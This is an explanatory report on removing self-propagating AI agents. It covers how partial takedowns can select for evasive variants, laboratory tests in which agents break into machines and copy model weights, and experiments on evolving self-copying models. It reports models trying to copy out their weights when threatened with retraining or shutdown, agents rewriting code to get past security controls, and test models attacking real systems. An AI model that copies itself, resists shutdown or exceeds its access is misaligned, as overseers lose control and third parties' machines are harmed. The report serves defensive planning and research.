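# Shutting down self-propagating AI agents without selecting for evasion

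## What it means for a shutdown to select for evasion

A self-propagating AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that makes working copies of itself on other machines without a person starting each copy. Computer worms have spread similarly for decades, and AI agents have now copied themselves in controlled tests. Any program or agent that does this is a *replicator*, and each running copy is an *instance*. A *shutdown campaign* is a planned effort to remove every instance or stop the spread. Defenders can seldom reach every machine at once, so campaigns tend to consist of *partial takedowns*, which remove some instances, or some of what they depend on, and leave others able to multiply.

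The instances that survive a shutdown may not be representative of the original population. If they escaped because of a trait that their copies inherit, the population that grows back will be harder to remove than the one before it. A group of instances that share an inherited difference is a *variant*, and *selection* is a change in the mix of variants because some survive and copy themselves more than others. Writers on AI risk already assume that selection will favour *evasion*, meaning any trait that lets an instance escape removal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, says that copies which better evade detection "will naturally outcompete and replace less capable variants". Whether this happens depends on conditions that a shutdown campaign can partly control.

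### A worked example

Suppose a replicator has 10,000 instances, and one in a hundred is stealthy because of some inherited difference in how it runs. A takedown removes 95% of the ordinary instances and 20% of the stealthy ones. The surviving instances of both variants multiply at the same rate until there are 10,000 again, and the defenders repeat the same takedown.

| Takedown | Ordinary before | Stealthy before | Ordinary left | Stealthy left | Stealthy share of survivors | Share of all instances removed |
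|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 100 | 495 | 80 | 14% | 94% |
| 2 | 8,609 | 1,391 | 430 | 1,113 | 72% | 85% |
| 3 | 2,789 | 7,211 | 139 | 5,769 | 98% | 41% |

The stealthy share rises from 1% to 98% in three rounds, and a takedown that at first removed nearly every instance now removes less than half. The pattern is simplest to describe using odds, the number of stealthy instances divided by the number of ordinary ones. A stealthy instance survives a round with probability 0.80 and an ordinary one with probability 0.05, so each round multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16. The odds start at 1/99 and are 16ⁿ/99 after *n* rounds.

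That factor depends only on the ratio of the two survival rates. If the defenders' method removes 99% of ordinary instances instead of 95%, the factor rises from 16 to 80, and the stealthy share after one round is 45% instead of 14%. But 80 stealthy instances survive in either case, so the share by itself is a poor measure of harm. If nothing had grown back between rounds, the same three takedowns would have left the same 98% stealthy share, but in a population of about 52.

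The assumption of equal regrowth favors the stealthy variant, because an instance that keeps quiet may also copy itself less often. Since 16 is four doublings, the stealthy share would not rise from one cycle to the next if ordinary instances doubled four more times than stealthy ones between takedowns. Formal models include such reductions in growth, along with new variants that appear during the campaign.

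### Terms from the study of malware

Much of the practical experience with removing replicators comes from malware, so this report uses some malware terms. A *worm* is a complete program that runs and spreads by itself, whereas a virus must attach itself to an existing program or file to spread, according to the IEEE. A *botnet* is a network of infected machines ("bots") under one controller. In older botnets, the bots get their orders from a *command server*, and defenders who shut down that server cut every bot off from its controller at once. A *peer-to-peer botnet* has no central server to shut down because its machines pass instructions to one another.

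Defenders often attack a botnet's command channel because they cannot clean the infected machines. *Analysis of Peer-to-Peer Botnet Attacks and Defenses*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, explains that most botnets are large and include machines beyond the defenders' control, so curing all or most of them is usually not feasible. Defenders commonly use a *sinkhole*, a server that receives the traffic that infected machines would otherwise send to their controller. They usually set one up by taking over the domain names that the malware contacts, according to Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Event and HTTP Event Reports March 2022* (2022). A sinkhole cuts a bot off from its controller and reveals the bot's address, but the malicious program stays on the machine.

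This approach transfers poorly to an AI agent that takes no orders. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that "there is no single off switch" once such an agent replicates outside the infrastructure that launched it. A company can still cut off an agent that rents the company's model, but not one built on an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the risks of releasing such weights spread irreversibly and that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

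### The conditions for selection

The usual conditions for selection come from the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive or reproduce, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in this respect. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and one of his examples is bare RNA copying itself in a test tube. In experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, a chemical inhibitor slowed the copying of ordinary RNA to one doubling every 4.1 minutes, while a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, if the two types start in equal numbers, the mutant outnumbers the ordinary RNA by about 35 to 1 after twenty minutes, even though the ordinary RNA keeps increasing throughout. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

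Selection also doesn't require the variants to compete for anything scarce. Lewontin pointed out that two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Stealthy instances can therefore take over a population even when there are enough vulnerable machines for every instance.

Each condition can fail, and a campaign goes differently when it does.

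If instances don't vary, luck decides which ones survive a shutdown, and the survivors are no harder to remove than the others were. A worm that copies itself exactly is close to this case. The shutdown may still fail because the survivors can spread again, but the same method should work as well the fifth time as the first. AI agents are less likely to be this uniform, since instances may run on different models or carry different instructions. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* observes that every new model adds to the variation on which selection can act.

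Whether copies inherit an advantage can depend on where they run. An instance may survive only because it happens to be on a machine that no authority can reach. Its copies don't share this advantage if they land on machines everywhere, but they do if they land mostly on neighbouring machines in the same unreachable network. For the next takedown, that is as bad as an inherited trait. Similarly, a habit that an AI agent picks up while running and records in its notes passes to its copies only if the notes are copied too. Inheritance doesn't require close resemblance. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that parents and offspring need only be more alike than randomly chosen individuals of different generations.

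Defenders have the most direct influence over the remaining condition, unequal survival. If the takedown in the worked example removed 95% of both variants, 500 instances would be left and 1% of them would still be stealthy.

Godfrey-Smith also discusses a population in which some individuals die and none reproduce. The mix of types changes, but he regards this culling as only part of a process of selection. A takedown is a cull of this kind, and the surviving agents complete the process when they copy themselves. The time between takedowns therefore matters as much as the takedowns themselves.

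Philosophers have found counterexamples to every short list of conditions for natural selection, and two of them matter for a shutdown campaign. Lewontin's 1970 wording required that fitness itself be heritable. Godfrey-Smith objects that a heritable trait is enough: if tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation, height spreads, even if height makes no difference in the next. Similarly, one takedown can spread a trait among replicators that is useless against a different kind of takedown, so the survivors may be as easy to remove by a new method as the original population was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports the other counterexample, from Samir Okasha. A trait may help parents leave more offspring, and offspring may generally resemble their parents, but the trait may still not spread if the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose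 offspring don't resemble them. Defenders who want to know whether selection has occurred should therefore test the survivors' descendants as well as the survivors.

It is disputed how far this applies to AI. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in April 2026 that AI systems able to evolve may soon emerge. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their warning that if human control over the copying of AI systems is imperfect, selection will most favour traits that help a system escape that control. This seems too strong as a general law. Imperfect control selects for nothing if it is equally imperfect for every variant, as the case of 95% for both variants illustrates. The warning is more persuasive as a prediction about long campaigns, in which an evasive variant has many chances to appear and needs to appear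 only once.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who is less alarmed, replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction. Both sides distinguish a "breeder" setting, where people choose which systems to copy, from an "ecosystem" setting, where they do not. For now, people mostly make that choice. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that humans will, at least initially, decide which AI systems receive computing power and so which lineages grow. A replicator at large is no longer in the breeder setting, because defenders influence which instances die but have little control over which ones multiply.

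Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, concede that the self-copying seen in AI systems so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". A shutdown campaign could still select for evasion, because selection can act on variants whatever their origin, even if their ability to copy did not evolve. Planners therefore need a way to check a particular replicator. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask regulators for an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover the whole agent system around a model. A campaign could begin with a narrower version that checks whether the instances differ, whether their copies keep the differences, and whether the planned measure would hit some variants harder than others.

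### Three routes to a harder population

A population can become harder to remove after a takedown without undergoing selection. A human operator may redesign the replicator, or the agents may learn from what they observed.

A shutdown selects among variants that existed before the defenders acted, such as the 100 stealthy instances in the example. Defenders can weaken this selection by narrowing the gap in survival between variants. They can look for evasive instances before they act and apply different removal methods together, so that an instance that evades one is still exposed to another.

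An operator can redesign agents to evade shutdown even if the existing instances are all identical. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise of peer-to-peer botnets, such as Storm and Waledac, to attackers gradually realising the limitations of central command servers. Even if every bot in an older network had been identical and defenders had removed them all, the operator would have learned the same lesson. Defenders then adapted with methods such as index poisoning, which puts false records into the directory where bots look up their commands. Wang and colleagues calculated that where this method works, a peer-to-peer botnet is no harder to defend against than a centralised one, but the same chapter describes a design change that an operator could use to defeat it. Equalising survival rates across instances does not prevent this kind of redesign. Defenders have to target the operator instead,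 through arrest, loss of money or infrastructure, a blocked channel for updates, or secrecy about how the takedown worked.

Older malware offers less guidance on learning by the agents themselves than on the other routes to evasion. An AI agent that observes a takedown, or reads about one, might change its behaviour while it runs, without needing any agents to die, a new generation to appear or an operator to intervene. According to the HUN-REN Centre, evolvable AI could pass on such acquired traits and improve itself by design, whereas organisms must wait for useful mutations. The remedy for this route is to limit what surviving agents can observe and tell one another, which favours sudden, simultaneous action over a series of small trials they could learn from.

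The routes can combine. If an agent learns to hide and its copies inherit the habit, the next takedown can make the habit more common by removing more of the agents that lack it. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can act on variation that is directed, even toward adaptive traits, though selection then explains less of the outcome.

Timing helps distinguish the routes. Selection changes the mix at a rate predictable from survival figures, redesign tends to arrive as an update or a new release, and learning appears as changed behaviour in instances that were already running. In the worked example, selection raises the stealthy share from 1% to 14% after one takedown. If the share were 60% instead, selection alone could not explain it. Redesign or learning might be responsible, but the most likely explanation is perhaps that the initial count missed stealthy instances, because they are hard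 to count.

### Staying undetected, surviving removal, returning

Evasion takes different forms, and they distort a campaign's figures in different ways.

The count of survivors leaves out any instance that stays undetected. Suppose that in the worked example the defenders remove every instance they find, but find only one in five of the stealthy ones. They would remove about 9,425 instances in the first round, 8,457 in the second and 4,092 in the third. From their records, each round would look like a complete success against a shrinking population, even though there were 10,000 instances before every round.

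Defenders can at least see when an instance survives removal, because they know where it is and their attempt to remove it fails. The program may withstand the attempt, or the machine may be outside their legal reach. Defenders can count these failures, and a rising failure rate is an early sign that the mix of agents is changing.

An instance can also return after a successful removal, either from a backup or in a new release. A backup made before the campaign restores the old population, including the ordinary instances. This undoes both the removal and the selection, so the original takedown should work again. A new release, however, may incorporate what its makers have learned since. A count of running instances doesn't include either one, so it can be zero while stored copies remain.

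The BADBOX case shows that seizing a botnet's command servers may not end the threat. The German government seized and sinkholed BADBOX's servers in December 2024. NCSC Ireland reports that researchers at the security company Human disclosed details of BADBOX 2.0 in March 2025, and that Shadowserver has since sinkholed nearly three million infected devices. The order of events does not prove that the operators rebuilt in response to the seizure. But some of these devices were infected before anyone bought them, so cleaning devices already in use will not end the problem while infected ones are still being sold.

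## AI agents that copy themselves: test results and ways to stop them

To copy itself onto another machine, an AI agent has to gain control of that machine, move its files there and start the copy. The files include the model's *weights* (its trained parameters) and its *harness*, the ordinary program through which the model issues commands and reads the results. Researchers first tested these steps separately and began testing them together in 2026. The tests give people planning a shutdown a first idea of how quickly surviving copies could multiply again and what they would need to do so.

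### Copying onto a machine that is already open

The early tests did not require the agent to break into a computer. Researchers at Fudan University asked two open-weight models to make running copies of themselves, and the models succeeded in 50% and 90% of trials, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In March 2025 the same group reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

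Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues took a more cautious view after building RepliBench, a set of tasks that cover obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, setting up on new computers and staying there. They tested five leading models and judged that none was yet a credible threat, though all succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of solving a task at least once in ten tries. But RepliBench did not test whether a model could do the tasks in sequence, and a model that passes them one by one may still fail at that.

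### Breaking in and copying

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In each run, the agent ran on one machine, and a second machine hosted a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used a single prompt to instruct the agent to break into the second machine and set up a full copy of the model and harness there. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests.

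| Model doing the work | Released | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
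| Qwen3.5-122B | – | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | – | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The best rate rose from 6% to 81% in less than a year, but the best rate for models that copied themselves was 33%. Claude and GPT models run on their makers' servers and cannot reach their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore left behind a Qwen model, which would attack the next machine with Qwen's skill. This makes the 33% rate the relevant one for a population that spreads by itself.

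Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only 8. By May 2025, the Claude models could already break into targets this easy reliably, and nearly all the later improvement was in moving large files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. These are ordinary system administration tasks, which AI companies train their models to do well for legitimate reasons.

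The researchers also let copies make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, breaking into each through a different flaw. This was a single chain, so it shows that repeated copying is possible but doesn't give a success rate. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the targets differed from step to step.

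Much of the task was easier than it would be in practice. Each target had one simple flaw, lacked a firewall and intrusion detection, and stored login details where the agent could find them. The prompt named the target, and every target had the powerful graphics processors (GPUs) that large models need. Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines with such GPUs that are both reachable and vulnerable.

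### Spreading through a network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the agent must find its own targets. They released one agent into an isolated imitation of a company network and let it run for seven days. The network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. They repeated this test 15 times. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. The team explain on their blog, CleverHans, that earlier debate had dismissed such small models as too weak to pose a serious threat.

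On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and placed running copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Individual agents identified the flaw in 82% of attempts but exploited it in only 44%, mostly because they wrote faulty code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37% in Clark (2026), *Import AI 467*. The worm spread anyway because each new copy could try again on machines that other copies had failed to take over.

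A population of agents grows if each instance makes, on average, more than one new copy before defenders remove it. At a success rate of 6% per attempt, an instance needs an average of about 17 attempts to make one copy, and at 33% it needs about three. An unreliable agent can therefore still spread if nobody interrupts it. Defenders can stop this growth without finding every instance if they cut the time each one has for attempts.

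Guan and colleagues also made the task easier. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none ran software that would detect or resist an intruder. The team supplied special tools for the copying step, which succeeded on 88% of the machines the agent had taken over. To save hardware, they had all agents share a pool of GPUs, so the main runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured machine. In a separate test, the worm did this in 22 of 32 attempts.

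The team gave the worm no features meant to hide it, so the experiment cannot show how well such an agent would evade defenders. However, several times an agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, in some cases to get past local security controls, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The worm's design also allows surviving copies to reinfect cleaned machines. Agents share the passwords they find, so a cleaned machine that keeps its old password may be reinfected immediately.

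### Running on cheap devices

Both tests relied on GPUs, which few machines on the internet have. In October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked whether a replicator could do without them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they argue that small models may be months away from spreading across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

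The evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of replies to take over one machine.

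To test copying, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines to imitate Android devices and placed a worm on one. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

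Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the notes. This may matter for shutdown campaigns because copies could pass on notes about a failed takedown in the same way.

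### How fast survivors could regrow

Estimates of growth differ enormously. Palisade's researchers found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every instance makes one attempt an hour and a third of attempts succeed, as with Qwen3.6-27B, the population would grow by a third each hour and double in about 2.4 hours, as long as easy targets with GPUs don't run out.

In experiments by Guan and colleagues, one agent became about 21 in a week, an average of one doubling every 38 hours. The number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, then levelled off as the harder targets remained, so the doubling time was not constant. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days for household devices.

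These speeds affect how quickly the agents recover from a takedown. In the worked example of repeated takedowns, the first takedown left 575 of 10,000 instances, and the survivors needed a little over four doublings to return to 10,000.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time for 575 survivors to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt an hour, a third succeed, unlimited easy targets | 2.4 hours | 10 hours |
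| Average over seven days on the 33-machine networks | 38 hours | 6.5 days |
| Household devices, taking "days" to mean three | 3 days | 12 days |

At the fastest rate, defenders who need a day to prepare a second round would face a full population again. At the slowest rate, they would have over a week before the population recovered. Even that is little time by current standards, since the median firm takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to figures Palisade cites from the security company Mandiant.

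This fast rate could not last, however. A population that doubles every 2.4 hours would have to double 100 times in 10 days, and it would run out of machines long before that. In practice, the supply of suitable machines would limit how fast the population grows, and nobody has measured that supply for AI agents. A takedown can add to the supply if defenders clean machines without repairing the flaws, because the surviving agents already have a way into them.

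### Whether agents try to copy themselves when threatened

In all these tests, the researchers told the agent to spread. Other experiments examine whether a model would copy itself without being told to, and several use a threat to the model as the trigger.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises the main results. In a 2025 experiment, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes a simulated test in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning it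 was about to be shut down.

These are responses to staged situations. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own evaluations up to late 2025, even though measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% in two years. But a shutdown campaign would create the same trigger as the staged tests. If agents at large react the same way, news of a coming takedown could make them copy themselves faster, which is a reason to give them little warning.

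### What the critics dispute

The objections to Palisade's study mostly concern size. The Qwen3.5-122B weights take up about 119 gigabytes, while a classic worm is a tiny file. Cybersecurity experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate at present because it needs so many resources.

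Palisade's researchers accept that replication leaves visible traces, but they doubt that defenders would act on them in time. Their agents moved the files by several methods and set up each copy a little differently, so no fixed signature would catch them all. Large transfers of model files are also routine in organisations that work with AI. Both sides seem right about different networks, since such a transfer would stand out in an ordinary office but not in a data centre full of the GPUs that agents of this size need.

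Anthropic's critics were harsher. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were told to spread and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) records similar points from others, including the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv.

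Zhou and Freeman had conceded much of this in their original post. They described their result as an upper bound on real success because of the missing login. They also disclosed that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, since the imitation devices were too small for it. This second limit is more damaging, because the warning is about agents with no central point that defenders can switch off, and an agent that needs a large server has one. The claim about ovens and television boxes remains a forecast until someone shows a small model directing its own spread from cheap devices.

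Kurtzer's complaint that the programs showed no agency matters less for a shutdown, because defenders have to remove the same copies whether an agent decided to spread or a criminal told it to.

The study by Guan and colleagues had a warmer reception. David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto who did not take part, called it a "wake-up call" in an interview with Scientific American. Its limits are still the most relevant to a shutdown campaign, because the networks had no active defenders.

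### What the agents depend on

A self-copying agent needs several outside resources, and each gives defenders a point where they can stop it. The number of points available to them depends on whether the agent rents those resources.

| What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | Still needed with open weights on stolen machines? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model, used over the internet | The model provider | No |
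| Money for a model or for machines | Payment firms, banks | No |
| Rented machines | The cloud company | No |
| Sites that host weights and software | The site's operator | Sometimes |
| Hardware that can run the model | The owner or the hosting company | Yes |
| Machines it can break into | Owners and software makers | Yes |
| Connections between machines | Network operators | Yes |

*Model providers.* Some agents consist of little besides instructions. *Personality self-replicators* explains that an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, is defined by about 50 kilobytes of text files. That is less than a two-millionth of the size of the weights in Palisade's tests, so the objection about suspicious traffic does not apply. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a self-replicating attack that spreads among such agents, of which over 40,000 were active.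 These agents can multiply with very few resources, but they rely on someone else's model. If a company supplies that model, it may be able to cut off many of them at once by recognising the text they share. But text is easy to alter, so copies could come to differ in ways that defeat such a filter.

An agent that rents its own hardware needs a steady income. Palisade estimates that a machine able to run the smaller Qwen models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 a month per instance. Few agents could earn that without leaving a trail of payments. An agent that steals computing power avoids this constraint completely. With Guan and colleagues' worm, the victims pay for the hardware and electricity, so each additional infection costs the attacker nothing.

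Removing a model from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, would stop only the agents that download their weights there, and every surviving instance would be one that can copy itself without the site. Most of Palisade's successful agents copied the weights from the machine they were running on. A smaller number downloaded them from Hugging Face, without any suggestion from the researchers. Agents may also need to download ordinary software to get a copy running, but a site cannot easily block them from it without blocking everyone else.

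*Hardware.* A model on stolen machines still needs hardware to run on, and this may be the most promising dependency that remains. In the worm's design, infected machines without a GPU send their queries to infected machines that have one. Only 5 of the 33 machines in the test network counted as GPU machines. If defenders disabled every machine able to run the model and blocked access to any outside the network, the remaining copies could not use the model, including copies that nobody had found. Guan and colleagues write that disabling "any subset of compromised hosts" would not neutralise the worm, because the others redirect their queries, but this cannot be true of a subset that contains every machine able to run the model. Disabling them all would be harder on the open internet, where the GPU machines have many owners.

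Patching worked well against older worms because each exploited a fixed list of flaws, but an AI agent can look for others. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, and agents that could read the public advisories took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw is therefore no longer enough to stop the spread, though it still reduces the number of targets. Guan and colleagues also suggest using the same technology for defence, with agents that find and fix flaws for network owners.

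Copies that cannot reach other machines cannot spread. Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of network isolation and of "zero-trust" designs, which require a machine to prove its right to every connection, even inside its own network. Isolation slows hidden and visible instances alike, because defenders can divide the network without knowing which machines are infected.

### Whether anyone could shut down a spread agent

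Researchers who build these agents tend to think removal would be hard. Zhou and Freeman call it "challenging" and, like Palisade's researchers, point to the lack of a central off switch. In 2024, METR, which evaluates AI models, had already classed agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate category of threat, called "rogue replication".

These judgements are based on how the agents work, not on attempts to remove one. Palisade's researchers ended their own chain after the third copy, and Guan and colleagues treated the victims as passive observers, so the experiments measured how agents spread when nobody resists. An experiment that allowed defenders to remove machines during the seven days would provide much more evidence about shutdown. The 33-machine network would be suitable for this, and its creators plan to release it publicly.

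More recently, METR studied how AI companies use unreleased models internally. It concluded in 2026 that models have the means, motive and opportunity to run small "rogue deployments" inside these companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A company can turn off its own machines, so the main difficulty is noticing a rogue deployment. Stopping copies on other people's machines is harder because defenders also need every owner's cooperation.

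GovAI, an AI policy research centre, asked experts about the damage AI-enabled computer worms could cause rather than about removing them. Its *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* gives their estimates for a world in which the capability to build such worms is widely available. The median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most, but the estimates suggest that they did not expect defenders to contain every such worm early.

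Clark suggests that people may need a more radical remedy, which is to release their own AI agents onto the internet to attack hostile ones, as white blood cells attack germs. Such agents could match a replicator's speed, which human teams cannot. But to reach the machines that defenders have the least access to, they would have to enter without the owners' permission, and a fault in one could spread as widely as the replicator it was meant to stop. Guan and colleagues suggest that owners run defensive agents on their own networks, which avoids both problems but does not reach neglected machines.

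### Incidents outside the laboratory

AI models have already broken into real systems, both for human attackers and during tests. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, in which attackers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent then carried out 80–90% of the attack operations by itself, including stealing login details and data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes evaluations in which Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with a partner had left the environment connected, and the models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. In a separate case, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown flaw to gain internet access. Breaking in is only the first step of replication, and the accounts of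 Anthropic's incidents do not mention any copies that spread.

Anthropic's count of the incidents in its tests also shows how easily such counts can fall short. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. As Anthropic later explained, the scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including one with a fourth incident from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic could search records of its own models' actions, which defenders looking for a replicator on other people's machines would not have.

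## Whether self-copying programs evolve: experiments

The replication tests measured whether an agent could make a working copy of itself. Selection also requires the copies to differ in ways they pass on. Palisade's agents set up each copy a little differently, but those differences matter to a shutdown campaign only if later copies inherit them. Other experiments have studied inheritance more directly, mostly with programs much simpler than an AI agent.

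### How a language model can reproduce

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compares five ways for a language model to reproduce and asks whether each allows evolution.

| How the model reproduces | What the copy inherits | Where differences come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weight file | The exact weights | Nowhere | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Writes out a text that trains a new model | The text | Errors in writing the text | Evolves |
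| Copies its weights with random changes | The changed weights | The random changes | Dies out, stops changing, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaches a new model from its own output | The text and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Text passes on almost exactly, knowledge only in part |
| Copies its weights and trains the copy further | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | Not tested |

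Agents in the replication tests copied weight files, a process that is easy and exact, so copying created no variation in the weights for selection to act on. A takedown can still favour some instances over others, but only if they already differed when the campaign began (*standing variation*) or came to differ in something other than their weights.

Retraining from an inherited text has produced evolution, but so far only in tiny models. The text, which Hintze calls the genome, is a short program that trains a new model to write out the same program. Whatever the new model writes becomes the next generation's genome. The model generates each character partly at random, so it occasionally makes copying errors, which are the mutations.

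In the first version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation was fatal, because nearly any change to a program's code breaks it. Hintze then added comment lines, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One offspring had "evs." where its parent had "ever", and all 20 of its offspring repeated the error. Models of this kind can therefore inherit a non-fatal mutation.

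To see whether selection would act on such mutations, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, which made exact copies only 5.5% of the time. Each model had the same amount of computation and used part of it to train itself and the rest to make offspring. After 16 generations, the exact-copy rate averaged 92%. Two mutations account for the rise. One made the network wider and the other made it learn faster, and all 88 working models in the last generation carried both. The population nearly failed early on, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations one to three.

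An earlier version of the experiment rewarded only the speed of copying. A mutant that skipped most of its training took 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later.

Selection lowered the mutation rate in the successful population because most mutations do harm, so accurate copiers leave more working descendants. In models that copied their own weights with random changes, the rate sometimes fell to zero. Each model also wrote a controller for a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and the controller's score determined the model's chance of leaving offspring. Hintze ran 400 populations for up to 5,000 generations, and the average score of working models rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest of four mutation rates, most populations died out as damage built up, but in 12 the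 line of code that alters the weights turned into a comment, so the models copied themselves exactly from then on. When Hintze gave exact copies no chance of leaving offspring, all 80 populations in that test died out.

A replicator that has stopped changing is a fixed target, so a removal method that works on it should go on working.

A replicator that changes only part of itself can avoid this dead end. In another experiment, Hintze's models copied most of their genome faithfully but varied the 64 letters that made up the game controller. A separate program picked high-scoring offspring at each step, and the lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were still identical to their parent outside the controller. Parts of a genome that made no difference to success decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts that nobody selected for, and 26 of them had errors after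 300 steps. An evasive trait might fade in the same way during a long gap between takedowns, if the replicator copies itself imperfectly and the trait brings no other advantage.

These models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters. Hintze also tested a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million. The parent wrote a large body of text, and a child model with random initial weights learned from it. After about two billion tokens, the child copied the genome well but recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. Making the child took about two days on a data-centre processor or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that making 100 better-taught children would take four and a half years on one such card, and concludes that evolving a population of good copies this way is infeasible for now.

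In the remaining method, which is untested, a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further. The copy would keep its parent's abilities and could pass on what it had learned since. This would take one short training run. Of the five methods, it seems the most likely way for a capable replicator to change its weights between generations, so the lack of experiments is a serious gap.

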